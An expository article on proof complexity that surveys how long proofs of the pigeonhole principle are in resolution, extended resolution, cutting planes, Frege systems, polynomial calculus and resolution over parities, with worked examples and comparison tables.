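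The theorem is again about growth. For 64-bit numbers, (n/log n)^(1/4) is less than 2, so the bound gives no useful limit at the word sizes processors use. The slow performance of solvers at 32 or 64 bits may have other causes, as it does for commutativity. The major bit-vector solvers, such as Bitwuzla, cvc5 and Z3, already rewrite products into a standard order and grouping before they produce any clauses, so the SAT solver underneath never has to prove associativity. Before Liew's result, it was possible that better heuristics would make this rewriting unnecessary. The theorem shows that, for large enough numbers, no heuristic that stays within resolution can do so.

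## How do new definitions make the proof short?

Haken's bound applies to refutations whose clauses contain only the variables p(i,j). It no longer holds if a proof can also introduce new variables as abbreviations for combinations of existing ones. With this one extra rule, PHP(n) has refutations of about n⁴ lines.

### The extension rule

G. S. Tseitin, who proved the exponential bound for regular resolution, also introduced the extension rule. For any two literals a and b, the rule allows a proof to add three clauses containing a new variable x:

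¬x ∨ a,  ¬x ∨ b,  x ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b.

The extension rule adds clauses that make a new variable x true exactly when a and b are both true, written x ↔ (a ∧ b). Resolution with this rule is called extended resolution. The literals a and b may be negated or come from earlier extensions, so repeated use of the rule can name any formula built from "and", "or" and "not". Hirsch (2026), in *Cutting Planes and other proof systems*, calls this a natural trick in ordinary mathematics, where people give a long expression a short name and then use the name.

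Adding the three clauses never makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, even though they do not follow from the original formula. That formula does not determine x, so if an assignment satisfies it, we can give x the value of a ∧ b. This satisfies the new clauses and cannot affect the old ones, since x does not occur in them. A refutation of the extended formula therefore shows that the original is unsatisfiable. This argument requires x to be new. For example, x ∧ ¬a is satisfiable, but adding x ↔ (a ∧ b) to it produces a contradiction.

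### Cook's proof

Stephen Cook published the short refutation in 1976, in *A short proof of the pigeon hole principle using extended resolution*. Given a supposed placement of n+1 pigeons in n holes, the refutation removes pigeon n+1 and hole n. A pigeon that was in hole n moves to the hole that pigeon n+1 vacated, and the others stay where they are. If the original placement met every condition, the new one correctly places n pigeons in n−1 holes.

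To express this, the proof introduces a variable for each pigeon i up to n and each hole j up to n−1:

q(i,j) ↔ p(i,j) ∨ (p(i,n) ∧ p(n+1,j)).

So q(i,j) is true if pigeon i was already in hole j, or if it was in the last hole while the last pigeon was in hole j. Two uses of the extension rule and three resolution steps produce this definition. Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, write it directly as four clauses:

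- D1: ¬q(i,j) ∨ p(i,j) ∨ p(i,n)
- D2: ¬q(i,j) ∨ p(i,j) ∨ p(n+1,j)
- D3: q(i,j) ∨ ¬p(i,j)
- D4: q(i,j) ∨ ¬p(i,n) ∨ ¬p(n+1,j)

The next task is to derive every clause of PHP(n−1) for the q variables.

For the "some hole" clauses, take any pigeon i up to n. If it was in one of the first n−1 holes, it is still there. Otherwise it was in hole n. Two pigeons can't share a hole, so pigeon n+1 must have been in some earlier hole j, and pigeon i moves to hole j. Either way, q(i,1) ∨ … ∨ q(i,n−1) is true.

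Resolution can follow this argument closely. Resolving pigeon i's old clause with D3 replaces each p(i,j) with q(i,j) for j < n, which gives q(i,1) ∨ … ∨ q(i,n−1) ∨ p(i,n). Resolving pigeon n+1's old clause with D4, and then with the "not both" clause for pigeons i and n+1 in hole n, gives q(i,1) ∨ … ∨ q(i,n−1) ∨ ¬p(i,n). Resolving these two results removes p(i,n) and leaves q(i,1) ∨ … ∨ q(i,n−1). The derivation takes 2n steps.

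For the "not both" clauses, suppose that q puts two pigeons i and k in the same hole j. There are three cases:

- Both were in hole j from the start, so they already shared a hole.
- One was in hole j and the other moved there. The move was possible only because pigeon n+1 was in hole j, so pigeon n+1 shared it with the pigeon that stayed.
- Both moved there, so both were in hole n.

Every case violates a "not both" clause of PHP(n). The case analysis takes eight resolution steps for each pair of pigeons and each hole.

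The proof now has all the clauses of PHP(n−1). It defines new variables from the q variables in the same way, derives PHP(n−2), and continues until two pigeons and one hole remain. The clauses then state that each pigeon is in the hole and that they are not both in it, and two resolution steps give ⊥.

### From four pigeons to three

In PHP(3), the first round removes pigeon D and hole 3. Every assignment violates at least one clause of the formula. One example puts A in hole 3, B in hole 1, and both C and D in hole 2. The variables a3, b1, c2 and d2 are then true, the other eight are false, and the only false clause is ¬c2 ∨ ¬d2.

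The new variables are called a1′, a2′ and so on. The variable a2′ stands for a2 ∨ (a3 ∧ d2), which is true because A was in hole 3 and D was in hole 2. The variables b1′ and c2′ are true because B and C have not moved, and the other three new variables are false. D shared hole 2 with C, so A now shares it with C after taking D's place, which violates ¬a2′ ∨ ¬c2′.

The next round removes C and hole 2, leaving two pigeons and one hole. A was in hole 2, but C was not in hole 1, so a1″, defined as a1′ ∨ (a2′ ∧ c1′), is false. B is still in hole 1. The violated clause is therefore the one requiring A to have a hole.

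Other faulty placements also lead to faulty smaller ones:

| Holes of A, B, C, D | Fault with three holes | New holes of A, B, C | Fault with two holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2, 2 | C and D share hole 2 | 2, 1, 2 | A and C share hole 2 |
| 3, 3, 1, 2 | A and B share hole 3 | 2, 2, 1 | A and B share hole 2 |
| 3, 1, 2, 3 | A and D share hole 3 | none, 1, 2 | A has no hole |
| 3, 1, none, 2 | C has no hole | 2, 1, none | C has no hole |
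| 1, 2, 3, none | D has no hole | 1, 2, none | C has no hole |

### How long is the proof?

Reducing PHP(k+1) to PHP(k) takes k(k+1) new variables, each defined by four clauses. The k+1 "some hole" clauses take 2(k+1) steps each to derive, and the k²(k+1)/2 "not both" clauses take eight steps each. The total is 4k³ + 10k² + 8k + 2 lines, which is of order n³ for the largest levels. Adding up all the levels gives n⁴ + (4n³ − n)/3 lines, not counting the clauses of PHP(n) itself.

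| Holes n | New variables | Lines in Cook's proof | Steps in Dantchev's resolution refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 116 | 36 |
| 10 | 330 | 11,330 | 33,280 |
| 20 | 2,660 | 170,660 | 1.2 × 10⁸ |
| 50 | 41,650 | 6,416,650 | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 100 | 333,300 | 101,333,300 | 3.3 × 10³³ |

At a million lines a second, Cook's proof for 50 holes takes about six seconds to write down, rather than thousands of years. However, the definitions don't shorten the proof when there are few holes. Up to seven holes, Dantchev's refutation is shorter than Cook's. Grosof and colleagues found that the shortest known proofs for up to seven holes came from CaDiCaL, an ordinary CDCL solver, after a checking tool had trimmed them. Beyond ten holes, the proofs from CaDiCaL and Kissat were far longer than Cook's.

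Grosof and colleagues measure length in DRAT, the standard format in which solvers record their proofs. One DRAT line can replace a chain of resolution steps if unit propagation can confirm the result, so they count only 26,169,100 lines in Cook's proof for 100 holes. They also found a proof of 2,456,527 lines, whose length grows as n³. Most of Cook's lines derive "not both" clauses, because every hole needs one for each pair of pigeons. In the smaller instances, they replace most of these clauses with further definitions. They take three pigeons at a time, introduce a variable y meaning that none of the three is in the hole, and treat ¬y as a single pigeon in the next group. This needs only about n² clauses per level. Their proof also uses a DRAT rule that is more flexible than the extension rule, and they leave open whether plain extended resolution can achieve n³.

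### What the new variables replace

Without the new variables as abbreviations, Cook's proof would be enormous. Each new variable is defined from three variables in the previous level, so writing out a last-level variable in terms of the original ones takes 3ⁿ⁻¹ occurrences, or about 1.2 billion for 20 holes. *The Complexity of the Pigeonhole Principle* describes Cook and Reckhow's version of the proof as a chain of ever smaller one-to-one maps, and notes that eliminating the intermediate variables makes the formulas exponentially large.

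Resolution has a further problem because each of its lines must be a clause. In PHP(2), the new variable for "B is in hole 1" abbreviates b1 ∨ (b2 ∧ c1), which is not a clause. Without the new variable, resolution needs two clauses to express this formula, b1 ∨ b2 and b1 ∨ c1. These are clause 2 and line 11 of the resolution refutation given earlier.

When k holes remain, the "some hole" clause for pigeon i translates back into 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ clauses in the p variables, so the number doubles with each level. There is one clause for each subset S of the removed pigeons, and no shorter list of clauses is equivalent. If S contains m pigeons, its clause means that these pigeons and pigeon i do not all fit into the m holes removed along with S. Dantchev's refutation consists of statements of the same kind, one for each set of holes. In Cook's proof for 20 holes, a single literal at the last level is equivalent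 to 524,288 such clauses.

This translation only shows that Cook's own proof becomes exponentially long in resolution. Haken's theorem shows that every other resolution proof using only the p variables is also exponentially long, and Cook's clauses show where the argument for that theorem stops applying. A clause has weight 15 if 15 particular pigeons must have holes to guarantee it. With 30 pigeons, the positive form of such a clause in the p variables has at least 225 literals. The "some hole" clauses at Cook's level with 15 holes also have weight 15, but they have only 15 literals. Haken's argument relies on each move of a pigeon changing a different variable. With Cook's definitions, many different moves can change the same variable, so a clause no longer has to be long to account for them all.

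Cook's proof follows the steps of a proof by induction, without counting. Each set of definitions describes a smaller instance, and each level repeats the same induction step with new variables. The proof for 21 holes is one level longer than the proof for 20, and neither contains a line that covers all n. Stating the step once for every n requires quantifiers, which propositional logic lacks.

### Extended Frege systems

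Extended resolution is as strong as extended Frege, a system that looks much more like ordinary logic. A Frege system is a textbook propositional calculus. Its lines can be any formulas, and it has a fixed, finite set of axiom patterns and rules, such as deriving B from A and "A implies B". An extended Frege system can also introduce a new variable as a name for any formula.

Buss and Nordström state that extended Frege and extended resolution p-simulate each other. Extended Frege can treat clauses as formulas and simulate each resolution step directly. Extended resolution can introduce a variable for every part of a formula, so that one literal represents the whole formula, and then simulate each Frege rule in a few steps.

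Naming a formula lets a proof reuse it without writing it out again, much as one gate in a circuit can feed several others. No one knows whether this makes extended Frege proofs substantially shorter than Frege proofs. The pigeonhole principle once looked like an example, because the only known Frege proof came from writing out all the definitions and was exponentially long. Then Buss (1987), in *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*, used counting to find Frege proofs of polynomial size.

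Buss (2015) later showed in *Quasipolynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* that even Cook and Reckhow's construction does not need exponentially long formulas. The construction's new variables describe paths. The path for pigeon i leads first to its original hole. If the proof has removed that hole, the path continues to the pigeon removed at the same time, then to that pigeon's hole, and so on until it reaches a hole that remains, which is pigeon i's place at the later level. A formula can express that such a path exists by naming a midpoint and describing each half in the same way. The resulting Frege proofs are longer than polynomial but far shorter than exponential.

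Nobody has proved a superpolynomial lower bound for Frege or extended Frege systems in ordinary two-valued logic. A bound for extended Frege would imply one for Frege, and *Exponential Gaps Between Intuitionistic Linear Extended Frege Systems* (2026) calls proving a bound for Frege a major open problem. Khaniki, Pich and Sokolov write in *Efficient adversaries* (2026) that existing lower bounds work only for very weak systems. The problem is open even for a restricted Frege system whose lines are fixed-depth circuits with parity gates.

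A recent theorem about circuits leaves the matter open. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, in November 2026. The theorem shows that circuits of additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant. It does not bound the length of propositional proofs. Khaniki and colleagues describe a link between the two subjects in the algebraic setting, but there a lower bound on proofs implies VP ≠ VNP, rather than the reverse.

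Buss and Nordström name only random formulas, among the families in their survey, as lacking known polynomial-size refutations in extended resolution, and the usual conjecture is that none exist. The pigeonhole formula has a short proof once the right definitions are added, so the difficulty is in choosing them. The extension rule permits any definition, and Luka and Vizel (2025) point out in *Property Directed Reachability with Extended Resolution* that it gives a search program no guidance about which ones to add.

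## Which richer propositional systems can count?

The pigeonhole principle has short proofs in propositional logic, without quantifiers or arithmetic, although people sometimes take Haken's theorem to mean otherwise. Extended resolution, a propositional system, needs only about n⁴ lines. Cutting planes and the ordinary textbook propositional calculus also have short proofs, which count the pigeons directly. Yet some systems that look much stronger than resolution still need exponentially long proofs. Whether a system has a short proof depends on what a single line of a proof can express.

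### Cutting planes

A line in a cutting-planes proof is a linear inequality with whole-number coefficients, over variables that take the value 0 or 1. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the "some hole" clause for pigeon i becomes

p(i,1) + p(i,2) + … + p(i,n) ≥ 1,

and the "not both" clause for pigeons i and k in hole j becomes p(i,j) + p(k,j) ≤ 1. A proof may add two inequalities or multiply one by a positive whole number. It may also divide. If c divides every coefficient on the left of a "≤" inequality, the proof may divide both sides by c and round the right-hand side down. This is sound because the left-hand side is always a whole number.

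In PHP(2), the three "not both" clauses for hole 1 become

a1 + b1 ≤ 1,  a1 + c1 ≤ 1,  b1 + c1 ≤ 1.

Their sum is 2a1 + 2b1 + 2c1 ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 gives 1.5 on the right, which rounds down to 1:

a1 + b1 + c1 ≤ 1.

Each of the three original lines concerns one pair of pigeons, while the new line limits the total number of pigeons in the hole. The same steps give a2 + b2 + c2 ≤ 1 for hole 2, so all six variables sum to at most 2. But adding the three "some hole" inequalities shows that the same six variables sum to at least 3, which is a contradiction.

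With more pigeons, adding all the pairwise inequalities at once gives too weak a bound. Four pigeons form six pairs and each pigeon is in three of them, so three times the number of pigeons in the hole is at most 6, which allows two. The proof therefore introduces one pigeon at a time. Suppose it has already derived x₁ + … + xₖ ≤ 1 for the first k pigeons. Multiplying this inequality by k−1 and adding the k inequalities that pair an old pigeon with the new one gives every variable coefficient k and a right-hand side of (k−1) + k = 2k−1. Dividing by k reduces the right-hand side to 2 − 1/k, which rounds down to 1.

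The refutation of PHP(n) takes n²(n+1)/2 + 2n² − 2n steps, counting every addition, multiplication and division. For 20 holes that is 4,960 steps, compared with 170,660 lines in Cook's proof and 120 million steps in Dantchev's resolution refutation. For 100 holes it is 524,800. No number in the proof exceeds 2n, so the proof is also short when measured in symbols.

The rounding is essential. If every variable is 1/n, each pigeon's total is exactly 1 and each pair in a hole adds up to 2/n, so every starting inequality holds. Adding and multiplying cannot produce a contradiction from inequalities that some assignment of fractions satisfies. Rounding excludes this assignment because the assignment puts (n+1)/n pigeons, which is more than one, in each hole.

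William Cook, Collette Coullard and György Turán published this kind of refutation in 1987, using a rule from integer programming. Buss and Nordström pair cutting planes with solvers built on inequalities. But Pudlák proved in 1997 that cutting planes requires exponentially long refutations of certain formulas about cliques and colorings of graphs.

### Counting in binary inside formulas

The lines of a Frege proof contain only variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", but these formulas can describe the digits of a number. Buss's 1987 proof uses such formulas to count.

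Let M(j) be the number of pigeons that sit in at least one of the first j holes, so M(0) = 0. No two pigeons share hole j, so including it adds at most one pigeon, and M(j) ≤ M(j−1) + 1. Therefore M(n) ≤ n. But each of the n+1 pigeons has a hole, so M(n) = n+1, a contradiction. To turn this argument into a Frege proof, Buss wrote each M(j) in binary, with one formula for each of its roughly log₂ n digits. A line such as M(j) ≤ M(j−1) + 1 is then a long but ordinary formula that compares digits.

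The hard part is keeping the digit formulas short. Without abbreviations, a formula's length can double with each level of nesting. If we add up the n+1 pigeons in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, the carrying in each addition adds extra levels, and the formulas' length grows faster than any polynomial in n.

Carry-save addition, a technique from hardware design, avoids most of the carrying. It replaces three numbers with two that have the same sum. The first has a 1 in each place where an odd number of the three have a 1. The second has a 1 wherever at least two of them do, shifted one place to the left. For example, 5, 3 and 7 are 101, 011 and 111 in binary. They become 0001 and 1110, which are 1 and 14, and both sets add up to 15.

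Every new digit depends on only three old ones, so a round of carry-save addition lengthens the formulas by a constant factor while removing a third of the numbers. After a number of rounds proportional to log n, only two numbers are left, and one ordinary addition finishes the count. A constant raised to a power proportional to log n is a polynomial in n, so the digit formulas have polynomial size. Buss then showed that Frege systems have polynomial-size proofs of the facts about these formulas that the argument needs, such as that one more pigeon raises the total by one.

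The formulas in this proof do get more deeply nested as n grows. *Exponential Lower Bounds for the Pigeonhole Principle*, by Beame, Impagliazzo and colleagues, gives their depth as log n. A system with counting built into its connectives can avoid this growth. *Pseudo-solutions of polynomial systems* (Krajíček, 2026) notes that constant-depth formulas are enough for an efficient proof if they may use threshold gates, which are true when at least a given number of their inputs are true.

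### Frege proofs of fixed depth

The depth of a formula is, roughly, the number of times its connectives alternate on the way from the outermost one down to a variable. *Lower Bounds on Inverse Cellular Automata via Proof Complexity* (Kapytka, 2026) gives a precise definition. A depth-d Frege system allows formulas of depth at most d. A clause has depth 1, so resolution is at the lowest level of this hierarchy. A bounded-depth system keeps d fixed while n grows.

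There was good reason to doubt that such systems could count, because constant-depth circuits were already known to be, in the words of *Lower Bounds for Bounded Depth Frege Proofs via Pudlák-Buss Games* (2010), "very inadequate for counting". Miklós Ajtai proved in 1988 that for every fixed d, the size of depth-d Frege proofs of the pigeonhole principle grows faster than any polynomial in n. His argument used nonstandard models of arithmetic and gave no explicit bound. Bellantoni, Pitassi and Urquhart replaced the model theory with a finite argument in *Approximation and Small Depth Frege Proofs*. Pitassi, Beame and Impagliazzo then proved exponential bounds in the journal version of *Exponential Lower Bounds for the Pigeonhole Principle* (1993), as did Krajíček, Pudlák and Woods independently in 1995.

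These proofs work by random restriction, which means fixing most of the variables at random and examining what remains of the propositional proof. *Lecture 6* (Huang and Goldstein, 2025), notes from a course by Toniann Pitassi, describes choosing most of the holes at random and putting a randomly chosen pigeon in each. This makes some variables true and many more false. Every inference in the propositional proof remains valid, and the proof now concerns a smaller pigeonhole formula, still with one more pigeon than holes.

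The restriction also simplifies the formulas in the proof. Near the bottom of a deep formula there are "ors" of short "ands". A result called a switching lemma shows that a random restriction very probably turns such a subformula into a shallow decision tree. Each path through the tree consists of a few questions of the form "which hole is pigeon 3 in?" or "which pigeon is in hole 5?", each depending on the earlier answers, and ends in true or false. We can write a shallow tree either as an "or" of short "ands" or as an "and" of short "ors". We pick the form whose outer connective matches the one directly above it, so the two layers merge. If the proof is small enough, one restriction simplifies all its lines in this way at once. After about d rounds, every line is a shallow tree.

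This alone does not give a contradiction, because every line of a correct proof is a tautology, and simplifying a tautology to "true" tells us nothing. But the trees can distinguish one tautology from another. They make far fewer queries than there are holes left, so we can always answer as though all the pigeons fit. If we allow only such answers, every leaf of each axiom's tree is true, and the rules of inference preserve this property. But the last line of the proof, the pigeonhole principle itself, has a tree whose leaves are all false, so a small proof cannot exist.

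The bound weakens quickly with depth because each round uses up most of the holes. In Huang and Goldstein's version, a round that starts with n holes leaves only about n^(1/6), so the proof size is at least 2 to the power n^(1/6^d). Kapytka quotes a slightly better lower bound under Ajtai's name, 2 to the power n^δ for any δ below 5^(−d) and all sufficiently large n. Even for d = 2, δ must be less than 1/25, and n^(1/25) reaches 100 only at n = 10⁵⁰. If d grows with n, the bound becomes trivial once d is around log log n.

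For about thirty years nobody could rule out polynomial-size proofs at depths of that order. *On small-depth Frege proofs for PHP* (Håstad, 2024) ruled them out by raising the lower bound to exponential in n^(Ω(1/d)). The exponent of n now shrinks in proportion to 1/d rather than exponentially in d, so the bound remains useful up to depths of about log n / log log n, close to the depth log n at which Buss's short proofs exist.

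Håstad proved this for a very sparse version of the formula, based on a chessboard with an odd number of squares on each side and white corners, so that there is one more white square than black. The white squares are pigeons and the black squares are holes. Each pigeon must go to a neighboring hole, so it has at most four choices. The formula also requires each pigeon to use only one hole and every hole to be filled. As with the sparse formulas for resolution, the lower bound carries over to the full formula. The improvement comes from a new kind of random restriction, which preserves the grid structure and leaves a much larger board after each round than the older restrictions would.

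Håstad also bounded the number of lines separately from their length. On an n-by-n board, a proof with no line longer than M needs a number of lines exponential in n/(log M)^(O(d)).

The dependence on 1/d is the best possible, because there are depth-d proofs of size exponential in n^(O(1/d)), a 2001 result that Håstad attributes to Atserias and colleagues. Extra depth therefore helps with counting, but no fixed depth gives polynomial-size proofs.

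### Polynomial calculus

Polynomial calculus replaces formulas by polynomials over a field, such as the rational numbers or the integers modulo a prime. A line is a polynomial, and it stands for the claim that the polynomial equals 0. From two lines a proof may derive any linear combination, and it may multiply a line by a variable. A refutation ends by deriving the number 1, which would mean 1 = 0. In Krajíček's encoding of the pigeonhole principle, each pigeon gets the equation

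p(i,1) + p(i,2) + … + p(i,n) = 1,

each "not both" condition becomes p(i,j)·p(k,j) = 0, similar products forbid a pigeon from using two holes, and p² = p forces each variable to be 0 or 1.

Polynomial calculus can carry out part of the counting argument, because adding equations is a basic step. Adding all the pigeon equations shows that the variables sum to n+1. For the holes, let y(j) be the sum of all the variables for hole j. When y(j) is squared, the products of different pigeons vanish, so y(j)² = y(j), and y(j) behaves like a variable that is 0 or 1. The total y(1) + … + y(n) is still n+1, which is too large for n such quantities, but polynomial calculus has no inequalities, so it cannot express this comparison. Modulo 2 the problem is worse, because the sum fixes only whether the number of occupied holes is odd or even, and half of all the ways to choose which holes are empty have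 the right parity.

In 1998 Razborov proved that every polynomial-calculus refutation of the principle, over any field, contains a polynomial of degree at least n/2 + 1. Linear algebra can find a refutation of low degree, but the running time grows exponentially with the degree.

A general theorem derives lower bounds on size from lower bounds on degree. It has the same form as the width theorem for resolution, and it gives no useful bound for PHP(n) for the same reason. As with resolution, the theorem does give a useful bound for the sparse formula built from an expander graph. Refutations of that formula need degree proportional to n, so their size must be exponential.

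The problem is hard for polynomial calculus because holes can be empty. If we add the equation y(j) = 1 for every hole j, so that each hole holds exactly one pigeon, the holes add up to n and the pigeons to n+1. Subtracting these totals gives 1 = 0, and no polynomial in the proof has degree above 1. The corresponding clauses don't help resolution in the same way, because Haken's lower bound still holds when they are added. Polynomial calculus can therefore compare two exact totals, but it can't efficiently use the fact that a total is at most 1.

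### Resolution over parities

Resolution over parities, or Res(⊕), combines clauses with arithmetic modulo 2. Each line of a proof is an "or" of equations such as x + y + z = 1, which means that the sum is odd. A proof may derive A ∨ B from A ∨ (u = 0) and B ∨ (u = 1), where u can be the sum of any set of variables. If u is always a single variable, this is ordinary resolution.

Itsykson and Sokolov introduced resolution over parities in 2014, and lower bounds for it were surprisingly difficult to prove. The first ones covered only tree-like proofs. Efremenko, Garlík and Itsykson later obtained exponential bounds for regular proofs. Byramji and Impagliazzo (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Bit Pigeonhole Principles in Bounded-Depth Resolution over Parities*, allowed much more general proofs but still limited their depth D, meaning the length of the longest chain of inferences, not the nesting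 of formulas. They proved that a refutation of depth D must have size exp(Ω(n²/D)). This bound is exponential in n when D is proportional to n, but it is trivial when D reaches n², so it does not rule out short proofs with very long chains of inferences.

All these pigeonhole results concern the binary encoding, which writes each pigeon's hole number in binary. With n = 2^ℓ holes, each number has ℓ bits, so the formula has (n+1)ℓ variables. For each pair of pigeons and each hole, a clause forbids both pigeons from having that hole's number. The encoding needs no clauses requiring each pigeon to have a hole, because every string of ℓ bits is the number of some hole. With four holes and five pigeons, there are 10 variables and 40 clauses.

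Braun (2026), in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, removed the restriction on depth in September 2026. Every refutation of this formula in resolution over parities has more than

exp(n / (32768·ℓ²))

lines, for every ℓ of at least 32. The smallest case the theorem covers has 2³² holes, about 4.3 billion. The exponent is then exactly 128, so the refutation has more than 10⁵⁵ lines, while the formula has about 4 × 10²⁸ clauses.

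Braun's proof assumes that a short refutation exists and turns it into a polynomial-calculus derivation of lower degree than is possible. Suppose a line of the refutation is the disjunction of the equations g₁ = 1, …, gₛ = 1. The obvious polynomial for this line is the product of the factors 1 − gᵢ, which is 0 exactly when the line is true. But its degree grows with the number of equations, which may be very large.

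To keep the degree low, Braun uses a construction from the 1990s that adds new variables. It replaces the long product by a product of only 3ℓ factors, each of the form

1 − (r₁g₁ + r₂g₂ + … + rₛgₛ),

with fresh 0–1 variables r in every factor. If the line is false, every gᵢ is 0 and the product is 1. If the line is true, random values of the r variables make each factor 0 with probability one half, so the product is almost always 0. Extra axioms, gᵢ times the product equals 0, force it to be 0 in that case. The short refutation now becomes a polynomial-calculus refutation of degree only 12ℓ + 1, however long its chains of inferences are.

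This does not yet contradict Razborov's theorem, which does not cover refutations with extra axioms and variables. Braun therefore has to remove the r variables, and the method depends on how many independent equations a line contains. If there are few, explicit low-degree polynomials in the original variables can replace the r variables. If there are many, the line is false only on the small set of assignments that make every gᵢ equal to 0. Braun looks for one nonzero polynomial f of low degree that vanishes on all of these sets.

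In an example from the paper, x, y, z and w are bits of four different pigeons. One line is false only when x = y and z = w = 0, and another only when x = y and z = w = 1. The polynomial x + y, modulo 2, is zero on both sets of assignments. In general, each small set imposes relatively few conditions on f. If the refutation has few enough lines, there are fewer conditions in total than coefficients of f that we can choose freely, so a suitable f exists.

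Braun then multiplies every line by f. Braun can now replace the r variables in all the lines at once, and the final line changes from 1 to f. This gives a derivation of f from the original pigeonhole equations alone, with degree at most about n/2. The last step shows that no such derivation exists. Razborov's theorem rules out deriving 1 at that degree, but this does not rule out deriving f, because some nonzero polynomials do follow from the axioms. Braun therefore proves a stronger statement, which rules out every nonzero polynomial in which, as in f, no term uses two bits of the same pigeon.

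Braun built the research framework, chose the problems and directed the AI models that produced the mathematics. Braun reports that GPT-6 Astra contributed most to the initial argument, and that Claude Fable 5.1 later formalized the exponential bound in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

Braun's theorem does not cover the ordinary encoding, PHP(n). Translating between the encodings replaces each ordinary variable with an "and" of bits, which usually makes a linear equation in the ordinary variables nonlinear. In October, Pang (2026) proved a lower bound of exp(Ω(n)) for both encodings in *A Degree–Size Relation for Resolution over Polynomials*, also with substantial help from an AI model. The bound holds for arithmetic modulo any fixed prime, even when lines contain polynomial equations of any fixed degree instead of linear ones.

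Pang's proof approximates each line directly by a low-degree polynomial, without the new variables, and cancels the errors with a common multiplier like Braun's f. It shows in general that a formula with short clauses needs exponential-size proofs in these systems if its polynomial-calculus degree is proportional to the number of variables. The sparse pigeonhole formula meets this condition, and the bound carries over from it to PHP(n).

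Arithmetic modulo a prime is essential to this theorem. Pang points out that the sparse formula, with the added condition that no pigeon uses two holes, has polynomial-size refutations in the corresponding system over the rational numbers. Cutting planes, which also uses ordinary rather than modular arithmetic, has short refutations of the pigeonhole principle too.

### Fixed depth with modular gates

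Resolution over parities is a small part of a much stronger system, bounded-depth Frege with modular gates. Formulas in the stronger system have fixed depth and can use "and", "or", "not" and gates that test whether the number of true inputs leaves a given remainder modulo a fixed prime p. It is not known whether the pigeonhole principle has polynomial-size proofs in this system.

The methods for plain bounded-depth Frege do not work once parity gates are added. Random restrictions work for the plain system because fixing most inputs simplifies an "or" of short "ands", but a parity gate remains a parity gate on the remaining inputs. Gates modulo 2 also make Håstad's chessboard formula easy. If every square is in exactly one pair, counting the pairs at each square gives a total equal to the number of squares, which is odd. But this total counts each pair twice, so it must also be even. A lower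 bound must therefore use a version of the principle in which a hole may be empty or a pigeon may use several holes.

For circuits with such gates, Razborov and Smolensky found another method in 1987, which replaces each gate with a low-degree polynomial that is nearly always right. In a proof, however, a few errors in each line can make an inference invalid. The polynomials with r variables in Braun's argument come from a 1990s attempt to get around this problem. In deeper formulas, the new variables of one layer appear in the definitions of the next, and Braun knows of no way to remove these nested variables. In September 2026, Krajíček proposed a different approach specifically for the pigeonhole principle. To prove the lower bound this way, it would be enough to show that a certain kind of search tree must fail often enough when it looks for a pigeon and a hole that a random partial placement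 has left free.

Pang's method extends to deeper formulas, but only under a strong condition. At depth 2, a formula is hard if its polynomial-calculus degree is at least v/2 − o(v), where v is the number of variables and o(v) is a vanishing fraction of v. At greater depths, the allowed gap below v/2 is even smaller.

Conneryd (2026), in *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates*, found formulas that meet the depth-2 condition. They are random formulas with v·2ᵏ clauses of k literals each, where k grows with v but no faster than log v. With high probability, they are unsatisfiable and polynomial calculus needs degree above v/2 − 4v/√k to refute them. Their depth-2 refutations therefore have size at least exp(Ω(√k · log v)), which is superpolynomial. This is the first October result for a Frege system whose formulas can mix modular gates with the usual connectives,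 rather than only for "ors" of equations.

Conneryd also proved that the same random formulas have refutations of degree v/2 − v·ln(k)/(2k) + O(v/k). At depth 3 or more, this degree is too far below v/2 to meet Pang's condition, and no known formula of polynomial size meets it.

The pigeonhole formula does not meet the condition even at depth 2. PHP(n) has n(n+1) variables, so to meet it, every polynomial calculus refutation would need degree close to n²/2. However, Dantchev's resolution refutation has width n, and polynomial calculus can simulate it with polynomials of degree about n. Conneryd's theorem shows that lower bounds for modular gates can be proved at depth 2, but the pigeonhole principle will need a different argument.

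The table lists what each system needs to refute PHP(n), or equivalently to prove the principle.

| System | What a line can be | Size of proofs for n holes |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | a clause | exponential, at least 2^((n+1)/21) lines |
| Polynomial calculus | a polynomial equation over a field | exponential, with degree at least n/2 + 1 |
| Resolution over parities | an "or" of linear equations modulo 2 | exponential, at least exp(Ω(n)) lines |
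| Frege of fixed depth d | a formula of depth at most d | exponential in a power of n that shrinks like 1/d |
| Frege of fixed depth with modular gates | the same, plus gates that count modulo a prime | unknown |
| Frege of fixed depth with threshold gates | the same, plus gates for "at least k" | polynomial |
| Frege | any propositional formula | polynomial |
| Extended resolution | a clause, which may contain newly defined variables | about n⁴ lines |
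| Cutting planes | a linear inequality with whole-number coefficients | about n³/2 lines |

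## What does first-order reasoning add?

All the propositional proofs described so far get longer as n grows, because propositional logic cannot express "for every n". First-order logic has variables that range over objects, with the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"), so a single statement of the principle can cover every n.

### One proof for every n

Write R(x,y) for "pigeon x sits in hole y", with pigeons and holes numbered from 1. According to the principle, no n and no relation R satisfy both of these conditions:

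∀x ≤ n+1 ∃y ≤ n R(x,y)

∀x < x′ ≤ n+1 ∀y ≤ n ¬(R(x,y) ∧ R(x′,y))

The proof is by induction on n. With one hole, pigeons 1 and 2 would both have to be in it. For the induction step, assume that n pigeons never fit into n−1 holes, and suppose that R fits n+1 pigeons into n holes. Define a new relation for the first n pigeons and the first n−1 holes:

R′(x,y) ↔ R(x,y) ∨ (R(x,n) ∧ R(n+1,y)).

This step comes from Cook's extended-resolution proof, in which the pigeon in the last hole moves to the last pigeon's hole. Under R′, every remaining pigeon still has a hole and no two share one, so n pigeons fit into n−1 holes, which contradicts the assumption.

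The first-order proof states each step once, while Cook's proof has to repeat it for particular pigeons and holes, as these counts for 20 holes show.

| Step of the induction proof | Cook's proof repeats it for | Repetitions for 20 holes |
|---|---|---|
| Define R′ | every pigeon, hole and level | 2,660 |
| Show that every pigeon still has a hole | every pigeon and level | 209 |
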